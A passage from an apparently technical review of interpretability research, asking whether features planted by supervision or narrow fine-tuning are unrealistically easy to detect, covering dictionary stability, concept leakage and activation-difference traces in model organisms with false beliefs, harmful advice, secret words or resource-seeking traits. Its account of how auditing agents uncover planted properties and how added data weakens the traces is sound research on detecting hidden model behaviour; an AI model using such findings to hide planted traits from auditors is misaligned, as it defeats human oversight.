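The directions of the unstable entries provide some evidence of crowding. Gerasimov and colleagues calculated an effective number of dimensions for each group, which is lower when the directions are concentrated in part of the space. It was about 80 per cent of the available dimensions for stable entries and 59 to 65 per cent for unstable ones. Part of this gap is expected because there were about a fifth as many unstable entries as stable ones, and a smaller set of vectors fills a space less evenly. But the unstable entries of one autoencoder also lay in much the same region as those of another, even though the individual directions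 didn't match, so the autoencoders apparently divided up the same region in different ways.

The researchers then built artificial activations in which two groups of features differed only in crowding. They placed 80 features in general positions in 32 dimensions and squeezed another 20 into a plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every random start, while an entry for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding can therefore make features unstable even if they aren't rare. In a real model, crowding and rarity may both affect features, so we can't tell from an unstable or missing entry which one is responsible.

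Autoencoders can also reliably recover features that share dimensions. They found the 80 features even though there were only 32 dimensions, which limited the features' average capacity to at most 0.4. A planted feature that an autoencoder finds every time may be no better separated than these.

Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. One that penalised activity instead of keeping a fixed number of entries active had only 0.3 per cent unstable entries at about the same sparsity, though it reconstructed the activations less accurately. In the fixed-number type, about 8 per cent of entries were still unstable even after longer training, on 10 billion tokens.

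### Natural features that are nearly always on

Some dictionary entries are active on a large fraction of all tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) repeatedly found the same dense entries in GPT-2. The two densest were active on about 40 and 35 per cent of tokens, one growing stronger towards the end of a text and the other towards the beginning. Another was active on about 20 per cent of tokens and seemed to respond to repetition. Dense entries often came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, which the paper attributed to a failure of training.

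Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue instead that dense entries reflect the language model rather than the autoencoder's training. They defined an entry as dense if it was active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. They trained an autoencoder on a late layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense entries from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense entries. When they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of other entries, the new autoencoder did learn dense ones. If dense entries were only a by-product of training, they should have appeared in both cases.

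They also found opposite pairs in several models and types of autoencoder, most clearly among entries active on more than 30 per cent of tokens. An autoencoder's entries can't be negative, so it needs two of them to represent one quantity that takes both positive and negative values. For example, a pair for "early in the text" and "late in the text" may just represent position. Such pairs resemble the antipodal pairs in the toy model, but those consist of two different features that share a dimension. The capacity formula gives each entry in an opposite pair at most 1/2, even if their common line is orthogonal to everything else in the network.

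Gemma 2 2B would have room for such lines. The researchers' counts imply about 100 dense entries in that late layer, which would need only about 50 of the model's 2,304 dimensions if they all came in pairs. However, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues measured the angles between dictionary entries, not how much the model's sparse features overlap with the dense lines. Removing the dense subspace showed where the dense signals are, but sparse features may also extend into it.

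A dense direction may also stand for different features in different texts. In the middle layers, the researchers found pairs of directions whose meaning seemed to change from text to text. The two directions of one pair stood for facts about casinos and the search for a buyer in one text, and for healthcare and a press conference in another. When the researchers pushed the model along these directions, a second language model judged whether the resulting text fitted either meaning. For the pairs that worked best, this second model was undecided in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when it saw examples from the same text, but in 53 to 80 per cent when the examples came from other texts. Each direction may work like a slot that holds whatever the current text is about. If so, a probe trained on one kind of text could read the direction almost perfectly there and fail on other kinds.

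Other dense entries lie in directions that have little direct effect on the model's choice of the next token. At least one pair of them affects how confident the model's predictions are. Before the model scores the tokens, it rescales the activations according to their overall length, so a large component in an otherwise unused direction shrinks the other components. Removing the pair made the predictions more confident, and the effect was smaller when the researchers held the rescaling fixed.

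A feature can therefore affect the readings of other features without overlapping with them. If the rest of an activation vector has length 10 and a planted feature adds an orthogonal component of length 5, rescaling shrinks all the other readings by about 11 per cent. A test that measures only overlap would miss this effect.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense entries. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and that others span the same subspace as the model's real dense features without pointing in the same directions. Dense features that are constantly active together are hard for an autoencoder to separate.

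### A few enormous activations

Natural features can also be large and constant, the other two properties that make planted features easy to find. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a handful of activations in many language models are thousands of times larger than the rest. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. These activations always occurred in the same two entries of the activation list, and only at the first token of a text and the first full stop or line break.

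Their values barely changed from one text to another. In the larger LLaMA2-13B, the largest activation averaged about −1,278 with a standard deviation of only 15. The researchers tested what the models used them for with the two kinds of replacement described earlier:

| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average score on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 69.0% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.8% |
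| Massive activations set to their average | 5.47 | 68.9% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model stops working without the massive activations but works just as well when they are held constant, so Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that they act as fixed biases. Their origin seems similarly simple. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced them to a single entry in the input of one part of the network. The value of that entry determines whether they appear.

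In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occur only at the first token, which is one token in 4,096 in the texts the researchers used. They are rare per token, but they occur in every text and matter more to the model than almost anything else. A natural feature can thus be rare, vital and enormous at once. Such a feature would also be extremely easy to detect, and its length alone could bring its capacity close to 1 in the capacity formula. But none of these studies measured whether other features use the same two entries as the massive activations at the remaining tokens, where the values are ordinary. Massive activations therefore show that natural features can be large and constant, but they don't show that a natural feature has a dimension to itself.

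### What to compare a planted feature with

Natural features range in frequency from one for a rarely mentioned borough to a position signal that is active on a third of all tokens. Comparing planted features with natural features as a group therefore mixes the effect of planting with the effects of frequency and importance. A planted feature could be cleaner than a typical dictionary entry because it is more frequent. The conjecture predicts a difference between frequent, important features and rare, minor ones, whether planted or natural.

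The evidence for that prediction in real models is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because most of them measured how easily a feature can be found:

| Study | What the researchers measured in language models | Overlap between features? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Angles between the output vectors of all tokens | Yes, but not by frequency |
| Merullo and colleagues | How well a linear map reproduces a relation | No |
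| Templeton and colleagues | Whether a dictionary has an entry for a concept | No |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Whether entries recur, what they contribute, how their directions spread | Only between dictionary entries |
| Sun, Stolfo and colleagues | Angles between dense entries, effects of removing them | Only between dictionary entries |
| Sun, Chen and colleagues | Size and constancy of activations | No |

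None of these studies shows that frequent natural features in a language model overlap less with other features than rare ones do. The toy models predict it. The studies of linear maps and dictionaries are consistent with it, but their results would also fit if frequent features were only learned sooner and found more easily.

A fairer test would match each planted feature with natural features that have about the same density, vector length and effect on the loss when removed. Researchers could then compare how much the readings along each direction vary on inputs where the feature is absent. If the planted feature still had less interference, something about planting itself would be responsible, such as training it last or on narrow data.

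The match also depends on whether one counts conversations or tokens. Half of the conversations in a fine-tuning set may contain flattery, but the flattery feature may be active on only 5 per cent of tokens. Its natural counterpart would then be a feature active on 5 per cent of tokens, which is more than ten times as frequent as the average entry in Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries but much rarer than a signal for position.

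## Does supervising a network's internal states give the supervised feature a clean dimension?

The most direct way to plant a feature is to add a loss term that specifies, for every labelled example, what a particular part of the activations must encode. If density and a high loss weight are enough to give a feature its own dimension, the effect should be clearest here.

### How the extra term enters training

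The total loss has the form

L = L_task + λ · L_supervision

where λ sets how heavily the supervision counts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used this form to train the concept bottleneck models mentioned at the start. One network identified 200 species of birds in photographs by way of 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. One of its layers had exactly 112 units, one per attribute, and the supervision loss penalised each unit for predicting its attribute wrongly. With λ close to 0, such a network is an ordinary classifier. A very large λ amounts to training the concept layer first and the rest afterwards. The researchers chose λ = 0.01 for the birds and λ = 1 for a second network, which graded arthritis in knee X-rays.

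In the toy model's terms, supervision raises a feature's importance. If a randomly chosen share s of positions has labels and the loss averages over all positions, the extra term adds about λs to the weight of errors on the feature. Labelling a tenth of the positions with λ = 10 therefore adds about as much as labelling all of them with λ = 1.

A rare feature stays sparse even when every example is labelled, because most of the labels mark it as absent. In the example with two features and one dimension, the importance needed for a whole dimension was 3 at a density of 0.5 and 199 at a density of 0.01. So a λ that is more than enough for a common feature may be far too small for a rare one.

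The pressure from supervision weakens once the network has learned the feature. For yes-or-no concepts, researchers usually use the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the unit's score is λ times the difference between the predicted probability and the label. If the concept is present, the gradient has size 0.5λ when the network gives it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01λ at a probability of 0.99. From then on, the task loss largely determines what else happens to the unit. A squared-error loss, by contrast, still has a gradient whenever interference moves the reading away from its target.

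A network can also reduce the cross-entropy loss to almost zero by making the feature's vector longer, as with the earlier feature of length 3, which was easy to read despite its overlap. Supervision may therefore produce a large feature with ordinary overlap.

### All of a concept, or only that concept

The usual supervision loss rewards a unit for containing its concept but does not penalise it for containing anything else. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, regard this as a basic design flaw. Suppose a positive value of a unit means "black wings" and a negative value means "no black wings". If the unit is 2 for black-winged birds photographed over water and 4 for those over land, it always identifies the wings correctly but also encodes the background. In the extreme case, a single unit could encode the entire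 image and still have a perfect score.

Almudévar and colleagues add a third term to the loss to prevent this. It penalises the squared difference between the unit's value and a target that depends only on the concept label. For yes-or-no concepts, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if absent. In the example, the values 2 and 4 each differ from the target by 1, so removing information about the background from the unit lowers the loss.

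This third term comes close to a direct penalty on interference. When the concept stays the same, any variation in the unit must come from something else. The unit's variation across inputs without the concept is the estimate of interference along a feature's direction suggested earlier. The fixed targets also set the size of the signal, so the network cannot make the interference negligible by lengthening the vector. The conjecture about planted features may depend on low overlap, which only this second kind of loss explicitly rewards.

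### Dimensions assigned by a compiler

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates a human-readable program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for language models. The compiler gives each variable in the program its own subspace throughout the network, orthogonal to those of all other variables. The network is not trained, so its clean dimensions result from the compiler designers' decision.

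One of their programs calculates, at each position in a string of letters, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Its network has 14 dimensions. Twelve represent the input, one indicates whether the current letter is an x, and one holds the running fraction.

Lindner and colleagues compressed these 14 dimensions into fewer to see how limited space affects the network. They trained a single matrix to do this and froze all other weights. The loss equally rewarded correct answers and layer outputs that matched the original network's, so it again supervised internal states. Six dimensions were enough to solve the task about as well as before.

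The researchers compared the directions of the variables in a version with eight dimensions. The input letter x, the indicator and the running fraction mostly kept separate dimensions. The letters a, b and c, which the calculation doesn't need, disappeared. The variables for the positions in the string, which are rarely active and never active together, shared dimensions. The toy model predicts this pattern, which here appeared in a network that carries out a calculation in several steps. However, x and its indicator overlapped because they contain much the same information, even though both are important for the task.

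A second program, which sorts numbers, gave a less clean result. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones averaged only about 0.8. The original used a separate dimension for each place a number could move to, while the compressed network seemed to store the place as a quantity along a single dimension. Even with a loss on every layer's output, training replaced the planted encoding with another that worked as well. Both networks are very small, but they show that researchers who know what they planted in a network may not know how it is encoded after further training.

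### Supervising what the network uses

A network may contain a readable variable without using it to produce its output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared a loss that trains a network to make a variable readable with one that trains it to use the variable. Each image showed four handwritten digits in a square. The network had to name one of the other three digits, depending on the top-left digit: the top right for 0 to 3, the bottom left for 4 to 6, and the bottom right for 7 to 9. The researchers assigned each quarter of an early layer to the digit in the same quarter of the image.

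For the loss on readability, they trained a linear classifier to read each digit from its quarter of the layer and let the network adapt to make this easier. For the loss on use, called interchange intervention training, they replaced one quarter of an image's activations with the same quarter from another image. Gupta and colleagues later adopted this exchange of activations. If the selected digit is a 7 at the top right, and the new top-right quarter comes from an image with a 5 there, the answer must change to 5.

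The researchers then measured how often such exchanges led to the right answer:

| Training | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| With a loss on readability | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| With a loss on use | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| With both losses | 99.10% | 96.64% |

The test images contained digits in places where they never appeared during training. The networks without the loss on use got none of these images right even without an exchange, so their low test figures are partly due to failing the task itself. The training images give a fairer comparison, and there too the loss on readability hardly changed how the network used the digits.

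Interchange training penalises other content in the supervised part only if that content affects the answer. If the top-right quarter also contained information about another digit, and that information affected the answer, an exchange would carry it over and cause an error. Content that doesn't affect the answer could remain there and disturb a probe.

Components outside the prescribed algorithm can also do some of its computation. Gupta and colleagues found that these components still influenced the output after ordinary interchange training, so they added a penalty for this influence. With this stricter loss, exchanging those components' activations had little effect. But the penalty can miss a constant contribution, because an exchange replaces it with the same value. When the researchers set components to their average activation, only those in the algorithm affected the output, but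 others also did when set to zero. A constant contribution would produce this difference, although Gupta and colleagues note that setting activations to zero is widely considered unreliable.

Each supervised part of these networks is a whole component with many dimensions, so the loss doesn't control how the directions within a component overlap. The researchers suggest supervising subspaces next.

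Gupta and colleagues trained their networks until every exchange in the validation set gave the right result. By then the gradients were very small, so training put little further pressure on the networks. The researchers think this may be why two gradient-based methods for locating a mechanism did worse than a method that tests interventions directly, though another gradient-based method did about as well as the direct one. Planting a mechanism this thoroughly may therefore make it harder to find with some tools, whereas the usual worry is that planted features are too easy to find.

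Interchange training is still in use. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies it to forecasts for people with type 1 diabetes. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes it for biostatistics, where the loss is again a task term plus λ times an interchange term.

Researchers can also control where a network learns something without adding a loss term on its activations. *Gradient Routing* (2024) masks gradients so that chosen training data update only a chosen region of the network, while the forward pass stays the same. Other data can still change that region unless they are masked too. The method also doesn't determine the angles between feature directions inside the region, so features localised there can still interfere with each other to any degree.

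### What else the concept units contain

Concept supervision makes concepts easier to read. The units in Koh and colleagues' jointly trained bird network predicted 3.1 per cent of the attributes incorrectly, compared with 9.3 per cent for linear probes on an ordinary network trained only on species labels. For the X-rays, concept supervision reduced the typical error from 0.68 to 0.54. Both comparisons use the same concepts with and without planting, so they support the first half of the worry about planted features, that a probe test would look better on a supervised concept than on its natural counterpart.

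The accuracy of the bird units, however, does not show whether they respond to the attributes or to the species. To remove noise from the labels, the researchers gave all birds of a species the same attributes, decided by majority, so a unit could predict "black wings" by recognising crows.

Such extra content in a concept unit is called concept leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tests for it by comparing networks that have only one concept unit with a predictor that receives the true value of the same concept. The networks' errors were much lower than the predictor's, so the unit must have contained information beyond the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that has to recognise men and encodes the name of a basketball team in its unit for "young".

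Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage for each unit separately. If cᵢ is the true concept, ĉᵢ the value of its unit and y the correct answer, their score is

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is the mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The score is positive if the unit is more informative about the answer than the concept itself is. A second score measures whether two units are more closely related than their true concepts are, which is closer to a measure of interference between two supervised features.

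A small λ allows a lot of leakage. In one artificial task, the answer was "yes" if at least one of two concepts was present. With λ = 0.01, the values of the first concept's unit were distributed more like the answer than like the concept. Leakage can occur even when concept accuracy is perfect. On images of simple three-dimensional shapes, Parisini and colleagues trained one network with λ = 0.1 and another with λ = 0.01, and both predicted all concepts and all answers correctly. The researchers then replaced the units' values with the true concepts. The first network did as well as a final stage trained on the true concepts, but the second scored 67 percentage points lower than that final stage, because it depended on extra information in the units.

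Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it. The fading gradient may help explain why, because a larger λ only multiplies a gradient that is close to zero once the unit predicts its concept well. Above a λ of about 10, training favored the concepts so heavily that the networks learned the task badly or leaked more. Raising λ helped less when the units could take any value than when they were probabilities between 0 and 1, which can carry less extra information.

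Training the concept part first avoids one cause of leakage. As *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) explains, the task loss then has no influence on what the units learn. But an experiment by Almudévar and colleagues shows that networks also keep information that training doesn't reward.

### The price of keeping other information out

Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of the images out of the list of concepts. They then measured how much the concept layer as a whole reduced the uncertainty about an omitted property, beyond what the true concepts already gave away. The figures are percentages of the total uncertainty:

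| Images and omitted property | Ordinary network | Concept supervision | Plus strong penalty on other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, horizontal axis | 35.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| MPI3D, vertical axis | 11.3 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Shapes3D, floor and wall colour | 45.5 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| Shapes3D, orientation | 42.7 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, other attributes | 19.8 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| Birds, other attributes | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

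MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs. Concept supervision removed some of the other information from the simple images, but much of it remained, including the vertical axis and the orientation, which were irrelevant to the task. The additional penalty removed both entirely, and all the networks still predicted the concepts in the simple images perfectly.

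A loss that rewards a clean unit does not guarantee that the network will learn one. On CIFAR-10, the penalty helped very little. The researchers acknowledge that highly varied images remain difficult, and they suspect that the result depends on the capacity of the rest of the network.

Keeping other information out can also greatly reduce accuracy on the task. In MPI3D and Shapes3D, where the task was to recognise the object's shape, accuracy fell from 99.9 per cent with ordinary concept supervision to 24.9 per cent with the strong penalty, and from 100 to 30.1 per cent, respectively. For the birds, it fell from 77.6 to 73.5 per cent. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a network achieves above the best that the true concepts allow. If that limit is about 25 per cent for MPI3D, the network with ordinary supervision needed leaked information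 to classify about three quarters of the images correctly.

On Shapes3D, a weak penalty reduced the information about floor and wall colour in the concept layer to 2.5 per cent. Information about the shape still passed through the layer, and accuracy on the task stayed at 100 per cent. A researcher who tested only for the colours would have wrongly concluded that the units were almost clean.

Supervision fixes where a feature can be read, and Koh and colleagues' error rates show that it does this well. That is often all a user of the network needs. However, the leakage results show that supervision doesn't keep other information out of the same place. The leakage matters more for the conjecture about planted features, because a direction that also varies with other properties of the input is not a low-interference dimension.

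However, concept layers probably exaggerate the problem. Everything the network needs for its answer must pass through a layer with one unit per concept, so useful information that isn't among the listed concepts can only pass through those same units. A layer of a language model has thousands of dimensions, so the network could store other information outside a supervised direction. Some concept networks also have a separate path for other information, a bypass that carries it from the input around the concept units. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), removing the bypass can greatly reduce their task performance.

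A bypass removes the need to hide information in the concept units but adds no penalty for doing so. The same holds for a wide layer in superposition, where an ordinary supervision loss doesn't penalize overlap with the supervised feature as long as a classifier can still read that feature.

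## What does narrow fine-tuning write into a language model?

Narrow fine-tuning adds a feature to layers that are already full of natural ones. Its training data also differ from the toy model's, because the topic of a narrow training set is present in nearly every example, while a toy feature is active in only some examples.

### Why a constant shift can be enough

Suppose a model would predict documents about cake baking best if it added a certain vector a to its activations, while other texts need no change. Let s be the share of training texts that are about cakes, and let the loss grow with the squared distance between the vector the model adds and the vector the text needs. If the model adds the same vector c to every text, its average loss is

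s‖a − c‖² + (1 − s)‖c‖²

This is smallest at c = sa, where it equals s(1 − s)‖a‖².

If all the training texts are about cakes, s is 1 and the constant shift c = a reduces the loss to zero. Adding the vector only to texts about cakes would work equally well, so training does not favor a model that detects the topic. Detecting the topic helps only if the data include other texts. The toy model's bias can likewise replace a feature that is always active.

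A constant shift also fits more easily into a full layer than a new varying feature, because it changes the reading of each natural feature by a fixed amount that later layers can learn to subtract. A varying feature changes those readings only on some inputs, so no fixed correction removes the error.

### Reading the shift on unrelated texts

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Julian Minder and colleagues looked for such shifts in 33 model organisms. They used seven language models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters and four kinds of training data:

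| Planted property | Training data | Organisms |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief | Synthetic documents that repeat a false claim, for example about baking cakes | 20 |
| Harmful advice | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports | 6 |
| A secret word | Guessing games in which the model hints at a word without saying it | 6 |
| A love of cats | Sequences of numbers that instil the preference | 1 |

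The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they computed the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations and averaged it over all the texts. This gave five vectors per fine-tuned model, which they interpreted in two ways.

The first method translates a vector into tokens. The researchers gave the model a short prompt in which every word is followed by an arrow and the same word. They replaced the activation at the last token with a scaled version of the averaged difference and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. For the organism with false beliefs about cakes, the top tokens included "Culinary". For the one with a preference for cats, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although its training data consisted only of numbers. Another language model, used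 as a grader, judged 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of organism and the model.

These percentages are somewhat generous because they come from the best of the five positions, and a grader had first chosen the scale at which each vector produced the most coherent tokens. Two other graders accepted fewer tokens when the relevance test was repeated. But with every grader, the activation difference produced many more relevant tokens than the average activation of either model did.

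The second method, steering, adds the averaged difference to the activations at every token while the fine-tuned model answers ordinary requests. Steered this way, a model fine-tuned on financial advice responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with tips about high-growth stocks. Steered answers generally resembled the fine-tuning data much more than unsteered ones did, so they can reveal what the data is like to someone who has never seen it.

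To measure how much these readings reveal, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning and could send a limited number of prompts to both models. For comparison, other agents received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests instead of the readings, and could send up to 50 prompts. A grader scored the descriptions from 1 to 5. A score of 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the broad objective, and higher scores required details such as the specific false claims.

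| Agent | Prompts allowed | Score of at least 2 | Score of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the readings and no prompts of its own still did far better than the one with 50 prompts and no readings. The result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of agent or grader, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as GPT-5 and three graders agreed closely on the scores. The chat-only agents did well on the guessing games, but only because the models fine-tuned for those games talk openly about them.

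Before the narrow fine-tuning, the models had been through chat training, the broad training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a further test on ten organisms, the researchers compared each fine-tuned model with its version from before chat training, so the difference included the effects of both kinds of training. The trace of the narrow fine-tuning was weaker, but the agents' scores did not change significantly.

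Comparing models before and after chat training alone revealed no clear trace. Three models fine-tuned on medical, food and satellite images fell between this result and that of the narrow organisms. Their trace was almost absent from the decoded tokens and faint in the steered texts, but an agent given only these readings still did better than a chat-only agent with 50 prompts. The training examples for these three models resembled one another less than those of the narrow organisms, which fits the idea that a shift becomes strong when all the examples have something in common.

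### Removing the shift

A shift can be readable without affecting what the model predicts. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by the evidence behind them and place successful decoding near the bottom. A stronger claim requires changing the feature and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

Minder and colleagues made such a change in three small models with planted false beliefs. Let δ̄ be the averaged activation difference. The matrix P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖² picks out the part of any activation that lies along δ̄. The researchers ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned activation h_ft with

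P h_base + (I − P) h_ft

where h_base is the original model's activation and I leaves a vector unchanged. The new activation matches the original model along δ̄ and the fine-tuned model in every other direction.

The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models, so the fine-tuned models use what lies along the direction δ̄. The loss on ordinary text fell in Qwen3 1.7B and a small Llama model, so fine-tuning had added something along δ̄ in those two that made ordinary text harder to predict. The researchers regard this as a form of overfitting.

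The third model, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse on ordinary text, but no more than when the researchers made the same replacement along control directions. Each control direction was the difference between the original model's activations at two random tokens. A random direction would have been too weak a control, since later layers may hardly respond to it. The replacement did some harm along the control directions too, probably because fine-tuning had changed Gemma's activations so much that any mixture of the two models disrupts it. The effect on the fine-tuning documents was still much larger along δ̄ than along the controls.

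The test does not separate a constant shift from a varying feature, because the replacement removes every change that fine-tuning made along δ̄. Suppose fine-tuning adds 1 along this direction on every text and another 2 on texts about cakes. The replacement removes both, while subtracting only the average difference on ordinary texts would remove the 1 and leave the 2. If the loss on the fine-tuning documents then rose as much as before, the constant shift would be responsible.

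Blocking the direction during training did not prevent the trace either. In another experiment on the same three model families, the researchers removed everything along the five averaged differences from the middle layer during fine-tuning. The trace weakened somewhat but remained substantial in all three, and the weakening was visible in the agents' scores for only one. Blocking should have had a larger effect if a planted topic depended on a few particular directions, so the models apparently encoded the same content along others.

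### Adding unrelated data

If the shift arises because every training text shares the topic, adding other texts should weaken it. Minder and colleagues tested this on the false beliefs with the same three small models. They kept all 40,000 synthetic documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts (ratios from 1:0.1 to 1:2).

The trace became much weaker even at 1:0.1. It fell to the baseline level in the Llama model and declined more gradually in the other two. At 1:1, no agent averaged a score above 2. At 1:2, steering had nearly the same effect as in the baselines for all three models, though some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

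At 1:0.1, cake documents still make up 91 per cent of the training texts, so by the formula above the best constant shift would be 0.91a, only 9 per cent shorter than before. The researchers rescale every averaged difference before they decode it, so a slightly shorter vector should produce the same tokens. The sharp decline with so little added data therefore suggests that the models learned something different, perhaps a vector that they add only when a text is about the topic. This would let them fit the planted documents without making ordinary text harder to predict.

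If so, the mixing results are weak evidence of how easily researchers could find the feature on texts where it is active. The tests used the first few tokens of unrelated texts, where a feature that is active only on its topic would not appear. Such a feature could still have a long vector or a dedicated dimension. Mixing removes the constant shift as an explanation for easy detection, but researchers would still have to measure the feature's length and overlap on relevant texts.

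Mixing in more ordinary text also weakened the false belief, which the researchers measured with multiple-choice questions, open questions and a comparison between a true and a false account. This effect was especially strong in the Llama model, where the trace had also disappeared fastest. For that model, weaker learning may explain part of the decline in the trace. Training on fewer synthetic documents also weakened both the trace and the belief.

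Mixing in general conversations had less effect on the organisms trained on harmful advice. They still gave misaligned answers, and how often depended much more on the topic of the advice than on the mixing. Their trace weakened but did not disappear, and agents with the readings still did better than the best chat-only agent. Only a comparison of organisms whose behaviour is equally strong can show whether mixing makes a planted behaviour harder to find or just weaker.

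Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while the model still learns the intended property. They caution that this may leave other artefacts of narrow fine-tuning in place.

### What the traces do not tell us

These experiments show that narrow fine-tuning leaves a topic-specific trace on texts where the topic is absent. A constant shift can leave a detectable trace along any direction, even one that overlaps heavily with those of natural features, because averaging over texts suppresses interference that varies from text to text. In the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 natural features, the interference on a single reading had a standard deviation of 0.22. A constant shift of length 0.3 moves that reading by about 1.3 standard deviations, which is easy to miss on one text. Averaging over 10,000 independent texts reduces the standard deviation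 to about 0.002, so the same shift is more than 130 standard deviations.

The study did not measure how much δ̄ overlaps with the directions of natural features, and it reports the average difference but not how much the difference varies between texts. The rescaling before decoding removes information about length. The unrelated texts gave the organisms little occasion to show the planted behaviour, so we cannot tell from the readings whether δ̄ indicates when the behaviour is active. The study supports the worry that model organisms are too easy to examine, but because of these limits it does not show that their planted features have dedicated dimensions.

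The trace also varies somewhat with token position and layer. Over the first 128 tokens of the texts, the researchers found less information at later positions, although the most informative position differed between organisms. In tests at four depths, the decoded tokens were more relevant in deeper layers, while steering worked best in the middle layers.

Part of an average shift may also be unrelated to the planted property. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compares 24 versions of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned to have a different trait, such as caring about humans or seeking resources. The average activation difference on 50 neutral prompts gives a direction for each model. All 276 pairs of directions had a positive cosine, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. About half the length of each shift lay along a single axis common to all 24 models, which seems to reflect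 fine-tuning in general rather than the specific trait learned.

Once the common axis was removed, traits that tended to exclude each other in the models' behaviour pointed in opposite directions no more often than random pairs did. A probe trained to distinguish a model organism from its original might detect the common axis rather than the specific trait, so other fine-tuned models with different traits make a better comparison.

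### How a change in weights becomes a shift or a feature

Activation differences are the result of changes in the weights, which researchers can examine without choosing any texts. Let W be a weight matrix before fine-tuning and ΔW the change that fine-tuning makes to it. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits the change into

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the vectors uᵢ all have length one and are at right angles to one another, and so do the vectors vᵢ. Given an activation a, the first term measures how far a points along v₁, multiplies the result by σ₁ and adds that amount along u₁. The numbers σᵢ, called singular values, are sorted from largest to smallest, so the first terms describe the strongest changes.

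A term can produce either a constant shift or a varying feature, depending on vᵢ. If vᵢ points along a direction that all activations share, the term adds nearly the same vector to the activations on every text. If vᵢ points along a direction that appears only after a certain phrase, the term adds uᵢ only after that phrase. In both cases, uᵢ is the direction that fine-tuning writes into the activations. The toy model's question about space is then whether uᵢ is new or the network was already using it.

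### Intruder dimensions

The answer depends partly on the training method. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, researchers keep W fixed and train two thin matrices B and A, whose product is the change:

ΔW = (α/r)BA

The rank r limits the number of terms in the decomposition of ΔW, and α scales the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Most of the organisms Minder and colleagues studied were trained with LoRA.

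In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) decomposed entire weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. They call a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. They examined the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix in Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on code or mathematics, and in RoBERTa, an older language model that they fine-tuned on six classification tasks.

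LoRA produced intruder dimensions in both models, at ranks up to at least 256 in Llama 2 and up to 16 in RoBERTa. These dimensions became stronger and changed direction during training, and larger training sets produced more of them, up to a point. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, even with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9, and instead made small changes to the strongest existing directions.

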